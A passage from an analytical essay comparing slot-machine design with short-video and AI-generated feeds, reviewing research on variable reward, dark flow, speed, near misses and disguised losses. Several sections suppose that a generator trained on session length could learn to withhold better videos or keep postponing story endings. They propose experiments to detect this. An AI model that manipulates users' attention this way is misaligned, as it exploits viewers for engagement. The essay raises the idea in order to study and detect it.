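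Players' beliefs also matter. In *A model-based analysis of impulsivity using a slot-machine gambling paradigm*, Paliwal, Petzschner and colleagues (2014) recorded 47 men playing 200 rounds each on a simulated machine. They compared simple reward learning with models in which players also form beliefs about how likely they are to win and how quickly the odds are changing. One of these belief-based models best predicted the men's scores on an impulsivity questionnaire. Many gamblers try to work out whether a machine is "hot", so two people on the same schedule may be responding to different beliefs about the machine.

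### Likes, habits and the next video

In the largest test of reward learning on social media, *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three hobby forums. They treated posting as the response and likes as the reward, and tested whether people posted again sooner when they had been getting more likes.

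Their model assumes that posting in quick succession takes effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. One simple way to write this trade-off is:

cost of waiting time t = C/t + R × t

C is the effort of posting and R is the average rate of likes. The best gap between posts is t = √(C/R), so it would halve if likes came in four times as fast.

The full model fit the behaviour of about 70 per cent of Instagram users better than a model in which likes had no effect. When a user's estimated reward rate was high, the gap between posts was about 18 per cent, or roughly eight hours, shorter. On the forums, it was 8 to 18 per cent shorter.

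Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment to test cause and effect. For 25 minutes, 176 people posted memes on a simulated platform and received either 0 to 9 or 10 to 19 likes per post. They waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts when likes were scarce. This shows that more reward leads to faster posting. The experiment didn't test whether unpredictable reward has the same effect, because the number of likes was equally unpredictable in both conditions.

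Rewards may matter less once posting has become a habit. Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations’ Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, reanalysed the Instagram data and found that likes led occasional posters to post again sooner but had little effect on frequent ones. They then followed 121 Facebook users for a week, with research assistants checking for new reactions about every 15 minutes. Only people with weak posting habits posted again sooner after a well-received post. Yet habitual posters said they cared about feedback at least as much as the others did, and they expected it to affect them.

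These effects were small, and frequent posters have less room to post faster. Still, the results suggest that rewards could help create a habit that later continues without them. If so, making likes more predictable might do more to prevent heavy posting than to reduce it in people who already post heavily.

Getting likes on a post also differs from finding the next video interesting. Posting takes effort and the likes come from other people over hours or days, while swiping takes almost no effort and the recommender supplies the next video at once. Evidence about posting therefore can't establish that unpredictability keeps people scrolling. *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, a dissertation about Twitter, extends the habit research to scrolling and attributes both frequent posting and frequent scrolling to habit.

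*Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026) looked at viewing more directly, by measuring how much effort people would make to earn time on an app. In the first of two experiments, 95 people were no more willing to work for time on TikTok than for time on Netflix, and they enjoyed TikTok less. This is evidence against the idea that TikTok's mixture of unpredictable rewards and personalisation creates unusually strong motivation, though the statistical support for there being no difference in willingness was weak.

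In the second experiment, with 235 people, removing TikTok's colour and sound made it much less enjoyable but didn't change people's general willingness to work for it. A measure of willingness that doesn't respond to such a large change might also miss a difference between TikTok and Netflix.

### A feed that always pleases

Feeds that generate content pose a problem for the comparison with slot machines. If a generator became so good that every video pleased the viewer, there would be no equivalent of a losing play and, once the viewer came to expect that quality, no prediction errors. If unpredictable reward is what holds people, such a feed should be less gripping than a slot machine.

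There are good reasons to doubt this prediction. Slot machines pay out rarely in part because every win costs the owner money, so their schedules don't show that people prefer rare rewards. A good video doesn't have to cost more to show than a dull one. In the experiments by James and by Lindström, people also responded more when rewards were more plentiful.

Even in gambling, the machine that pays back the most may not be the safest. In a simulation by Harrigan and Dixon, the number of players whose balance passed $1,000 at some point rose from 5 on the version with an 85 per cent payback to 54 on the version with 98 per cent. They suggest that the 98 per cent version, though it looks fairer, could pose the greater risk because more players get long sessions and large early wins.

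Rewards can also be reliable in one way and unpredictable in another. Zack and colleagues note that a reward with unlimited versions could keep producing prediction errors because each version is new. A generator could supply such a reward by making videos that are always enjoyable but whose content the viewer can't predict. In *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media*, Manuali (2025) argues that although gambling wins are uncertain, the absorbed state that many players seek is reliable, which may be part of the attraction.

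*Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025) simulated a recommender that learned which of four kinds of content rewarded a user most. The recommender found the best one and drew simulated users into overuse, although nobody had programmed it to be unpredictable. But the simulation assumed that prolonged use had harmful after-effects, and it counted any simulated user who didn't follow the best possible strategy as addicted. It shows that overuse could arise without a slot machine's reward schedule, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

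Whether training would favour steady quality or deliberate variation depends on what the engagement objective measures. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Steady feed | Mixed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average viewing time per video | 20 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Chance of continuing after each video | 95% | 97% |
| Average number of videos per session | 20 | 33 |
| Average session length | 6 min 40 s | 8 min 20 s |

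A system trained on viewing time per video would choose the steady feed, while one trained on session length would choose the mixed feed only if unpredictability raised the chance of continuing above 96.25 per cent in this example. Kuaishou's published reward formula scores videos individually, so a dull video gets no direct credit for making the next one more exciting.

An experiment could test whether unpredictability has this effect. Researchers would have independent viewers rate many videos out of 10, then randomly assign people to one of four feeds with equally varied topics.

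| Feed | Ratings of successive videos | Prediction if unpredictability matters most | Prediction if average quality matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always excellent | 9, 9, 9, 9 | Shorter sessions than the random feed | Longest sessions |
| Always good | 7, 7, 7, 7 | Shorter sessions than the random feed | Same as the two mixed feeds |
| Alternating | 9, 5, 9, 5 | Shorter sessions than the random feed | Same as the random feed |
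| Random | 9 or 5, with equal chance | Longest sessions | Same as the alternating feed |

Comparing the random and alternating feeds would isolate the effect of unpredictability, because both contain the same mixture of videos. Comparing the random feed with the excellent one would show whether a generator could hold attention better by not always showing its best videos. The researchers could then make every feed dull and measure how long people stayed. If partial reward has the same effect with videos as it does in the laboratory, people who had watched the random feed should be slower to leave than people who had watched the excellent one.

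To find out what a real system has learned, its developers could train one copy of the generator on viewing time per video and another on session length, then compare how much video quality varies. Variation alone wouldn't prove that the system was withholding better videos, since quality also varies because of errors and necessary experimentation. Stronger evidence would be that the copy trained on session length regularly showed a video it predicted the viewer would like less when a better one was available, and that sessions became shorter when the developers prevented this.

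## Speed, endless supply and absorption

Unpredictable rewards may help to explain why people keep playing slot machines, but some of the heaviest players say they don't play to win. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent 15 years studying video slot machines and their players in Las Vegas. She interviewed daily players and people in the industry, from mathematicians to executives, and published her findings in *Addiction by Design* (2012).

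### The machine zone

Many of these players wanted to reach "the zone", a trance-like state in which only the game matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a long summary of the book by an anonymous reader, explains that they resented anything that broke the rhythm of play, including a win. Some found even pressing the button distracting, so they jammed something into it to keep the machine playing. Sessions ended when the money ran out, which gambling researchers call "playing to extinction". One woman spent four days in a casino trying to lose everything, went home to sleep, found three nickels in her bedroom and drove back to lose them too.

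This seems to conflict with the idea that wins keep people playing. Both can be true if a win matters mainly because it pays for more play, but Schüll's account still implies that a big win could drive a player away. *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product* (Newall, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) reports something like this from an experiment with 990 British players of online slots. A model fitted to the results estimated the chance of quitting at 6.9 per cent after a win and 1.7 per cent after a loss, once people had seen several of each. However, participants could keep whatever remained of a £5 bonus, so they may have quit after a win simply to cash out.

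Schüll now applies her findings to phones. In Michigan Public's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids* (2026), an NPR report, she names four features that keep people using both slot machines and apps. Solitude removes the social cues that would prompt someone to stop. Bottomlessness means the activity has no natural end. Speed leaves little time between items. Teasing gives people almost what they want.

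A free feed is closer to endless than a slot machine, because a gambler eventually runs out of money. A viewer has to be stopped by something outside the feed, such as sleep or work.

Ethnography, the close study of people in their own surroundings, is good at discovering what an activity is like for those who do it. Few experimenters would have thought to ask whether gamblers dislike winning. But ethnography is much weaker evidence about causes. Schüll's most striking cases are people who already had severe problems, so we can't learn from them how many others play the same machines without trouble. Video slot machines also combine all four features, so watching people play them doesn't show which feature matters or how much.

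Her claim about speed has a similar weakness. Schüll concluded from the gambling industry's research that the faster people play, the longer they gamble. This pattern would appear if speed prolonged play, but also if the keenest gamblers played faster. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) describes a study in a British arcade in which regular gamblers played eight games a minute and occasional gamblers played six. Familiarity with the machines may explain the difference.

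### Dark flow

Psychologists have tried to measure the zone, which they call dark flow. "Flow" is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in an activity, which people usually find rewarding. The slot machine version is "dark" because players lose track of time as their losses mount, and because some people may seek it as an escape.

In *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (2017), Dixon, Stange and colleagues tested 136 regular players at a casino in Ontario, using a simulated game inside a real slot machine cabinet. Each player made 250 spins betting on one line of symbols and 250 betting on 20 lines at once. Both games cost 20 cents a spin and paid back 92.4 per cent. The single-line game had long losing streaks broken by fairly large wins, while the 20-line game produced small payouts much more often, many of them worth less than the stake.

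After each game, players rated five statements from "not at all" to "extremely". The statements covered how occupied they were with the game, how deeply they concentrated, and whether they forgot their surroundings, lost track of time or lost connection with the outside world. The dark flow score was the average of the five ratings.

People with more severe gambling problems reported more dark flow. The correlation was 0.57 on the 20-line game and 0.49 on the single-line game, which means the two measures share about a third of their variation on the first game and a quarter on the second. Dark flow on the 20-line game also correlated with symptoms of depression (0.51). Dixon and colleagues suggest that some people gamble because absorption stops them from dwelling on their troubles.

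The correlations don't show that absorption causes gambling problems, because people who already gamble heavily may become absorbed more easily. Everyone made the same number of spins, so the experiment couldn't test whether absorbed players keep going for longer. The researchers also deliberately recruited many people with gambling problems, which can make a correlation larger than it would be among ordinary players.

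Later results from the same laboratory were weaker. In *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect*, Kruger, Dixon and colleagues (2021) report that a second study found a correlation of only 0.25 between dark flow and problem gambling, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. The link with depression held up better, at 0.46.

Their own experiment gives better evidence that a machine's design affects absorption, because the same 110 people played both kinds of game. The researchers interrupted them every 50 spins to ask what they were thinking about. Players' minds wandered less on the 20-line game, and they reported slightly more flow afterwards, with an average score of 1.42 compared with 1.32 on a scale from 0 to 4.

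All of these scores depend on people describing a state of reduced awareness after it has ended. In *Investigating Flow State and Cardiac Pre-ejection Period During Electronic Gaming Machine Use*, Murch, Ferrari and colleagues (2020) noted that research on flow in gambling relies heavily on self-report, and they tested a measure of heart activity alongside the questionnaire. The questionnaire does make it easier to compare products, because its five statements would apply to a video feed if researchers changed the word "game".

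### Does faster play make people gamble more?

Harris and Griffiths found 11 studies of speed in gambling, nine of them experiments. Players generally preferred faster games and found them more exciting. Speed's effects on their behavior were less consistent, as these seven experiments show.

| Participants | Seconds per game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 779 gamblers in Australian venues | 3.5 or 5 | No significant difference in time, number of bets or losses |
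| More than 400 gamblers in Sydney venues | 3 or 5 | Slower games were less satisfying, but about as many people intended to continue (53% and 54%) |
| 24 gamblers in a laboratory | 3.5 or 5 | More games at the faster speed, but no significant difference in spending |
| 43 gamblers without gambling problems | 5 or 15 | More games at the faster speed, but no significant difference in time or money spent |
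| 15 people with severe gambling problems and 15 without | 2 or 3 | Of those with problems, 60% played until told to stop at the faster speed and 40% at the slower |
| 62 students | 0.4, 1.7 or 3 | No overall difference in bet size, but at-risk gamblers bet more than others at the fastest speed |
| 10 people in treatment for gambling problems | 2 or 10 | 56 games at the faster speed and 39 at the slower |

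The largest experiment, conducted in real venues, found almost no effect, although a difference of a second and a half may be too small to matter. The results that most suggest harm come from very small groups. The 60 and 40 per cent in the fifth row represent nine and six people.

Counting games can also give the wrong impression of how long people play. In the last experiment, 56 games at two seconds each take just under two minutes, while 39 games at ten seconds each take six and a half. People played fewer games on the slower machine but probably spent longer at it. Some regular gamblers quoted by Harris and Griffiths choose slower games because their money lasts longer.

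Philip Newall's team found the same pattern in a much larger experiment. They gave 1,002 experienced online gamblers a roulette game that ran either at normal speed or at no more than one spin a minute. According to *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, people with the slower game gambled less money but spent more time gambling.

For a gambler, that can still be a good outcome. The expected loss per hour is:

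plays per hour × stake × house edge

With a $1 stake and a 10 per cent house edge, someone who plays every three seconds makes 1,200 plays an hour and loses $120 on average. Someone who plays every five seconds makes 720 plays and loses $72. A minimum time per spin, which Britain now requires for online slots, can reduce losses even if people play for as long as before. A free feed mainly takes people's time, so slowing it helps only if they leave sooner, and the roulette experiment gives some reason to fear that they would stay longer.

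Speed might still make it harder to stop. *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal, and Dissociative Experience* (Harris, Gous and colleagues, 2020) tested 50 regular gamblers without gambling problems, who played 90 games at each of several speeds. They had to press the button when it was green and not press it when it was red.

| Seconds per game | Held back correctly | Dissociation score (5 to 25) | Approximate length of 90 games |
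|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65.8% | 6.5 | 2 min 15 s |
| 3 | 75.5% | 7.0 | 4 min 30 s |
| 4.5 | 86.7% | 9.8 | 6 min 45 s |

People had less control over their actions at higher speeds, although they didn't feel any less in control. They also reported less dissociation, a trance-like feeling, which is the opposite of what Schüll's account predicts. However, the slower sessions lasted longer, so people had more time to dissociate, and dissociation scores were low at every speed. An experiment with sessions of equal length would be a fairer test.

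Short pauses didn't help either. When a three-second pause followed a fast spin, people held back correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for a slow spin. That is a reason to doubt that a brief gap between videos would restore a viewer's self-control.

### Autoplay, infinite scroll and friction

Short-video feeds are slower than slot machines, since people typically spend tens of seconds on a video and about three to five seconds on a spin. Both take almost no effort to continue. In a feed, autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, and infinite scroll keeps adding material to the bottom of the page.

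*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested the first of these with 76 Netflix users in the United States. Turning autoplay off significantly reduced key measures of how much they watched. In the University of Chicago's *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, the senior author, Marshini Chetty, calls it one of the first studies to isolate the effect of a single feature designed to capture attention. The study is stronger evidence for bottomlessness than Schüll's interviews because it changed the default but kept the catalogue the same.

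The effect may not be the same size for short videos. Autoplay on Netflix removes a decision at the end of an episode, which is a natural place to stop. Viewers of a short-video feed face such a decision with every video, often less than a minute after the last one, and usually make it by swiping.

Evidence on infinite scroll is more about how people feel than how long they stay. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) describes earlier research in which people felt more in control when a feed no longer showed all its content in one endless stream. In another study, short delays before an app opened increased intentional use over time. These are benefits, but people who feel more in control can still scroll for a long time.

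Other researchers have tried interrupting people once they are scrolling. *Can't Stop* (2026) cites earlier research in which people took an average of 3 minutes and 31 seconds to stop after an interruption. It used this average to set how quickly its own visual and vibrating interruptions reached full strength. The average doesn't measure how much time an interruption saves, which depends on how long people would have continued without one.

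Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues (2025) found in *Scrolling in the Deep* that people responded more slowly to interruptions when they were at home and in a low mood. This resembles the link between depression and dark flow in casino players, and suggests that interruptions work least well for people who are scrolling to escape. Sleepy users resisted the interruptions less. Meinhardt and colleagues also warn that people become desensitised to interruptions that aren't adapted to their circumstances.

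### What changes when the supply is generated

Most viewers could never finish what a large video service already offers. Participants in *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026), an experiment on interrupting YouTube Shorts, watched YouTube for an average of 124 minutes a day and estimated that a third of this, about 42 minutes, was Shorts. At 34 seconds per video, that is about 74 videos a day, or 27,000 a year. Someone with broad tastes won't run out of existing videos at that rate, so adding generated ones doesn't make the feed any more endless.

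Someone with narrow tastes can run out of good videos. If a subject has only a thousand, the same viewer would finish them in two weeks. The recommender then has to repeat videos or offer less suitable ones, and either could prompt the viewer to leave. A generator can keep producing videos on that subject, which removes this stopping point.

Giving people more choice may do little by itself to lengthen their sessions. In their online slots experiment, Newall and colleagues gave some people four visual themes to switch between and others only one. Both groups made about 22 spins on average. The experiment is only a rough guide to variety in a feed, because the themes changed the game's appearance but not its payouts, and nobody could play more than 100 spins.

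An AI feed can also generate each video to follow on from the last. In *WatchLens*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested a simple form of continuity using existing videos. Thirty students used a video site for at least 20 minutes a day over four days, choosing from 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. For two days, the suggestions beside each video came from the same category as that video, and for the other two days they came from all five categories.

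| Median across participants | Suggestions from all categories | Suggestions from the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each video | 34.0 seconds | 44.8 seconds |
| Videos per session | 23 | 25 |
| Viewing time per session | 11 min 40 s | 17 min 59 s |

Sessions were more than six minutes longer with similar suggestions, mostly because people stayed longer on each video. But the chance of leaving the site after a video fell only slightly, from 3.0 to 2.5 per cent. The researchers had also set a minimum daily viewing time, so sessions may have been longer partly because people had fewer of them.

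The comparison probably exaggerates what a generator would add, because commercial feeds already learn what people like, whereas the students' alternative was a random mixture. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) gives a better idea of how much a mature recommender can still gain. In an experiment on 8.56 million subscribers, Netflix withheld about two months of improvements from some of them. The rest watched something on 0.21 per cent more days, which is less than half an extra day a year for someone who watches on 200 days.

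However, better selection can't turn unrelated videos into a continuing story, so generation might do more than Netflix's figure suggests. Xu and colleagues have already proposed advertisements that continue from one to the next. A continuing story could also help people stop watching, because its ending gives them a natural place to leave. Training a generator on session length would reward it for delaying the ending, while training it on satisfaction with each video might not. Researchers could test whether endings help people stop by comparing how long they watch the same generated story with and without an ending every ten minutes.

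A feature with a small average effect could still affect some people strongly. Newall and colleagues make this point about gambling, where a feature may barely affect most players but do much more harm to those who already have gambling problems. Studies of generated feeds should look first at people with narrow interests who now stop scrolling because they have seen everything on their topics, and at people who scroll to escape a low mood.

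## Near misses and losses presented as wins

Most plays on a slot machine lose, so the way the machine presents losses is much of what players experience. Researchers have concentrated on near misses, which look close to a win, and losses disguised as wins, in which the machine plays a celebration for a payout smaller than the stake.

### Two spins that lose

If three cherries win a prize, a player who gets cherry, cherry, lemon wins nothing, just as with three unrelated symbols, but the line looks close to a win. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) also describes a near miss in which the third jackpot symbol stops just above or below the payline, the row that counts.

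A near miss is useful in a game of skill. Pisklak and colleagues give the example of a novice basketball player, who learns from the throws that come closest to the hoop. A slot machine's next spin doesn't depend on the last one, so the player learns nothing from a near miss such as cherry, cherry, lemon. Skinner nevertheless proposed in 1953 that near misses encourage people to keep playing, and added that this "costs the owner of the device nothing".

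Barton and colleagues illustrate the disguised loss with the example of a player who bets 5 credits on each of 15 lines, or 75 in total. Some lines win, and the machine pays 30 credits with winning sounds and animations, even though the player has lost 45 credits overall.

Such results become common when people place several bets at once. In *Gamble While You Gamble*, Harrigan, Brown and MacLaren (2015) analysed Lucky Clover, an electronic bingo game in Ontario that plays much like a slot machine. One card has a 16.44 per cent chance of paying something. With four cards, the chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.8356⁴, or about 51 per cent, while the house edge stays at 8.9 per cent. In a simulation of 250,000 four-card plays, 32 per cent were ordinary wins and 19 per cent were disguised losses. So more than a third of the results that looked like wins cost the player money.

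In one play that Harrigan and colleagues describe, the player bets $4, one card pays $1, and the screen displays "WINNER! You win $1.00." The game also marks six near misses in flashing red. At the game's average rate of loss, someone who brought $20 and bet $1 a play would run out in about seven and a half minutes, after seeing about 116 apparent wins, 43 of which were actually losses.

### The Universal case

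In the late 1980s, the Japanese manufacturer Universal had slot machines in Nevada that worked in two steps. A random draw first determined whether the player had won. If the player had lost, a second program chose which losing symbols to show, and it favoured lines that looked close to a jackpot. This made near misses more common than they would have been by chance, without changing the player's odds of winning.

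By 1989, Nevada's regulators had ruled against the company. The state's Regulation 14 now requires a machine to display its outcome accurately. After selecting an outcome, the machine must not make a "variable secondary decision" that affects what the player sees.

Under this rule, a manufacturer can still produce extra near misses through the layout of the reels. For example, a machine with three reels of 20 positions each could have its bars placed in two ways.

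| Bars on the three reels | Three bars | Two bars, then another symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 and 4 | 64 in 8,000 (0.8%) | 256 in 8,000 (3.2%) |
| 8, 8 and 1 | 64 in 8,000 (0.8%) | 1,216 in 8,000 (15.2%) |

The jackpot is equally likely on both machines, but the second shows this near miss almost five times as often. Every spin is random and the display is accurate. Barton and colleagues report that an Australian standard goes further than Nevada's rule by banning intentionally designed near misses.

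### Arousal, memory and brain activity

Barton and colleagues reviewed 51 studies published by 2015, of which 41 examined near misses and 11 disguised losses. The clearest result, found in five studies, was that people who had experienced disguised losses overestimated how often they had won. In two of the five, the error depended on how many disguised losses people had seen, and two studies linked it to the machine's sounds.

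The effect of disguised losses on behaviour is less clear. In one experiment, 94 per cent of players preferred a game with many lines, but such games also pay out more often. The behavioural studies in the review measured which game people chose and how long they paused after a result, not how long they kept playing.

Near misses arouse players. Researchers usually measure this arousal through skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. The review's summary reports an increase in 10 of 11 studies, although its detailed results list only seven. Heart rate rose in two studies, fell in two and didn't change in two. Players generally found near misses unpleasant, yet nine studies reported that near misses affected people's motivation to play or persist.

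Brain scans during near misses most often showed activity in the insula (three studies) and the ventral striatum (two). Both areas respond to wins, but they also help process uncertainty and punishment, so their activity doesn't prove that the brain treats a near miss as a win. A study of patients with brain damage offers stronger evidence. Near misses didn't increase motivation in patients with damage to the insula, but still did in patients with damage to the amygdala, another area involved in emotion.

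The review found three studies in which near misses lengthened sessions and three in which they made no difference to the number of plays. Barton and colleagues nonetheless say studies consistently find that near misses encourage or extend play, which is hard to reconcile with an even split.

### The 30 per cent claim

Some researchers say that near misses prolong play most when they occur on about 30 per cent of spins. King-Parker and Sharman (2026) repeat this claim in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, reasoning that near misses at 15 per cent are too rare for players to associate them with winning, and at 45 per cent occur too often without a win.

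The claim comes from a 2001 experiment by Kassinove and Schare. Groups saw near misses on 15, 30 or 45 per cent of plays, and then both wins and near misses stopped. According to Pisklak and colleagues, the groups made an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 further plays. The famous peak at 30 per cent therefore amounts to about four more plays, or 20 seconds at one play every five seconds. Individual results also varied so widely that a few very persistent people could have raised the average. It is also puzzling that near misses would affect how long people continued, since nobody saw any during the final phase.

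*Autonomic responses during Gambling* (Hultman, Vadlin and colleagues, 2022) cites two other studies alongside this one in support of the 30 per cent figure. Neither supports it well. In one, people persisted most at 45 per cent, though the differences weren't statistically significant. The other, by Côté's team, used only one rate, 25 per cent. More seriously, a near miss came before every win, so nine of the 12 near misses did signal that the next play would pay. This gave players a good reason to continue after a near miss, which they wouldn't have on a real slot machine. In a further set of three experiments, only one found an effect, and the most effective rate in that experiment was 66 per cent.

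Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests. Students played a game in which three circles lit up in turn and three red circles won. After 300 plays, the wins stopped without warning. For some students, the computer replaced the wins with near misses, in which the first two circles were red. For others, it replaced them with "far misses", in which the last two were red, so the first circle had already ruled out a win. Among the 178 students who reached this stage, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how long they kept playing. Two similar experiments with eight pigeons each also found no significant difference. The birds pecked less with near misses in one (613 times compared with 784) and more in the other (678 compared with 573).

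These results don't prove that near misses have no effect. A statistical comparison of the students' data favoured "no difference" by only about 2.4 to 1. The game was also profitable, earning an average of 3 cents a play before the wins stopped. King-Parker and Sharman report criticism that the game lacked features of real machines, such as spinning reels. In the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*, Pisklak himself called for tests on problem gamblers.

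A third pigeon experiment raised doubts about the method. The birds learned that one coloured circle meant food was coming, and they pecked at it almost exclusively. Once the food stopped, showing that circle on 80 per cent of trials kept them responding no longer than showing it on 20 per cent. If such a strong signal doesn't prolong responding, this kind of test may not be able to detect a near-miss effect. That weakens the evidence both for and against the effect.

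Records from a real casino don't have this problem, but the only study of such records that Pisklak and colleagues describe covered just 36 roulette players. It found no sign that near misses led them to play longer or place more bets.

Later research has mostly measured other things. In *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*, Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024) ran a series of experiments with about 150 to 170 people each. After near misses, players said they were more motivated to continue, started the next spin sooner and placed larger bets. The experiments didn't test whether near misses made people play for longer.

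Grant and Provost (2025), in *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines*, tracked the eyes of 24 recreational gamblers after teaching half of them to associate near misses with the word "loss" and the other half with "almost". Over 36 near misses, the first group's glances at the symbol that had just missed fell from an average of 11 to 6, while the second group's rose from 10 to 14. This suggests that a near miss attracts attention partly because of how people interpret it. The study didn't measure how long anyone played, but the introduction to a 2026 study of brain responses, *Trait self-responsibility modulates neural responses to near-miss loss*, still presents stronger motivation to continue as part of the established near-miss effect.

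### Why arousal need not lengthen play

Hultman and colleagues' experiment helps explain how near misses can excite people without keeping them at the machine. They recruited 270 young adults in Sweden to play 60 rounds on a simulated machine and rate, after each one, how much they wanted to continue. The skin measurements cover only 178 of them, because the equipment failed for 69 and the researchers excluded another 23 whose skin didn't respond to at least half of their wins.

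| Outcome | Skin conductance response | Wish to continue (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.60 | 4.82 |
| Near miss, reel stopped just before the payline | 0.37 | 4.36 |
| Near miss, reel stopped just after the payline | 0.36 | 3.90 |
| Full miss | 0.32 | 4.11 |

Both kinds of near miss were more arousing than a full miss, but people were keener to play only when the winning symbol stopped just short and they could imagine it arriving. When it slid past, they seem to have felt frustrated. The two effects cancelled out, so the average wish to continue was almost the same after near misses (4.13) as after full misses (4.11). Skin conductance measures how strongly someone reacts, but not whether the reaction makes them want to continue or stop.

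A stronger urge to play may not change what someone does. In *Scratch card near-miss outcomes increase the urge to gamble* (Stange and Dixon, 2020), 138 people received a winning card followed by either a near miss or an ordinary loss. They could then keep their winnings or risk them all on another card. Near misses increased the urge to gamble, but both groups bought another card at similar rates.

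Near misses could even shorten a session while making it more expensive per minute. With $20 to spend and a 10 per cent house edge, someone who stakes 50 cents can expect about 400 plays. If near misses led them to raise their average stake to 55 cents, they could expect about 364, and playing faster would use those up sooner. Viewers of a free feed have no stake to raise, so near misses could not shorten their sessions in this way.

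### What a feed lacks

A player has to know what a win looks like to recognise a near miss. Slot machine players know before the reels spin that three cherries pay, so two cherries look promising. Someone swiping through videos has no such rule and can't see a better video that the recommender passed over, so a fairly good video doesn't seem like a near miss.

A disguised loss also needs a stake and a payout in the same unit. When a player bets 75 credits and gets 30 back, the loss is easy to calculate, which lets Britain ban online slots from celebrating such results. A viewer puts in time and gets enjoyment or information in return. They may later decide that it wasn't worth the time, but the feed hasn't presented a measurable loss as a win.

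Nevada's rule against secondary decisions has no direct counterpart for feeds either. Universal's machines produced a result before a second program determined how to show it, whereas in a feed the video itself is the result. Some parts of apps have visible targets, such as a hundred likes for a post that has 98, but these are separate from the stream of videos.

### Are apps teasing people?

The neuroscientist and psychiatrist Jonathan Morrow believes that feeds have their own version of the near miss. In KQED's *What Slot Machines and Apps Have in Common*, he explains teasing, the fourth of Schüll's features. He says that apps work out what a person wants, withhold it and offer something close. A few clicks later they offer something closer, so the person always feels the real thing is about to appear. KQED cites no study to support this account.

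People may well have this experience, but an inaccurate recommender would produce it too. Such a system shows something close to what the person wants because it can't predict exactly what that is. It then uses their clicks to improve its predictions, so the next suggestions come closer. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need the system's predictions as well as the videos it showed.

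| Explanation | What the records would show | If the system always had to show its top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate prediction | It showed its top choice, but the viewer liked it less than predicted | Nothing would change |
| Exploration | It sometimes tried videos whose appeal was uncertain | It would learn less about the viewer |
| Rules on variety or advertising | It passed over its top choice in predictable places | Sessions could become longer or shorter |
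| Teasing | It often passed over its top choice for a similar but less appealing video | Sessions would become shorter |

Teasing users by holding back what they want makes most sense when finding it would end the visit. Someone who opens an app for one particular recipe may leave as soon as they have it, so a system trained to maximize session length could do better by delaying it. But an excellent video might keep a person who is browsing for fun in the app longer, so withholding it could shorten the session.

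Even proof that an app withholds its best videos wouldn't show that near misses keep people watching. An experiment could test this by showing people half of a clip and telling them that the other half is somewhere in the feed, where it would always be the tenth video. The first nine videos would resemble the missing half for half the participants, and would be unrelated but equally enjoyable for the others. If fewer people gave up in the first group, that would support Morrow's claim.

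Such a result would still differ from a slot machine's near miss, because in a feed that is learning, a nearly right video can be a real sign that the right one is coming. Côté's experiment is a better comparison. Near misses in it did predict wins, which makes it a poor guide to slot machines but more relevant to feeds.

### Stories that stop one step short

A serial story with unresolved endings is the closest thing to a near miss that a feed could generate. The viewer knows what they are waiting for, such as the murderer's name, and can tell when an episode stops just before revealing it. A chatbot uses a similar device when it answers a goodbye by hinting at something left unsaid.

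Novelists and soap opera writers have long ended instalments this way, and their audiences reasonably return because the next instalment may well contain the answer. A generator could supply the next instalment immediately, instead of after a day or a week, and keep postponing the answer for as long as a particular viewer kept watching. If the answer never came, each ending would seem to bring the viewer closer to it without doing so, like a near miss on a slot machine.

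A serial could also contain something like a disguised loss. An episode titled "The Murderer Revealed" might only rule out one suspect, to triumphant music. The viewer has spent time rather than money, but the title at least makes a specific claim that can be compared with what happens in the episode.

Researchers could test the effect by generating one story with three versions of each episode's ending. The first would answer the main question and raise a new one, the second would stop just before the answer, and the third would stop several steps before it. If more people started the next episode after the second version than after the third, closeness would matter, as it is supposed to in a near miss. If the second and third worked equally well and both beat the first, leaving the main question unanswered would be enough to keep people watching. The researchers should also ask viewers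 the next day whether they were glad they had continued, since a good thriller would hold people's attention too.

A developer could test whether training produces the same pattern by rewarding a story generator whenever someone starts another episode, then comparing how many episodes leave their main question open before and after training. A large rise, especially if the answers also came later and later, would be evidence that the system had learned to withhold them.

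## Systems that adapt to the person using them

A manufacturer could build a slot machine that pays a small prize whenever the player seems about to leave. The machine might detect longer pauses between spins and then temporarily raise the chance of a win. It could still return 90 per cent of all stakes by paying slightly less to people who showed no sign of stopping. Britain forbids online games that work like this, and Nevada has related rules. Recommenders, however, are designed to respond to the person using them, and this is the largest difference between them and slot machines.

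### The ban on adaptive odds

The Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* (2021), last updated in October 2025, ban compensated games, whose odds depend on earlier payouts. The ban covers both automatic and manual changes to the odds during play. Games must also use random numbers in the order they arrive, so that a program can't keep drawing numbers until it gets a particular result.

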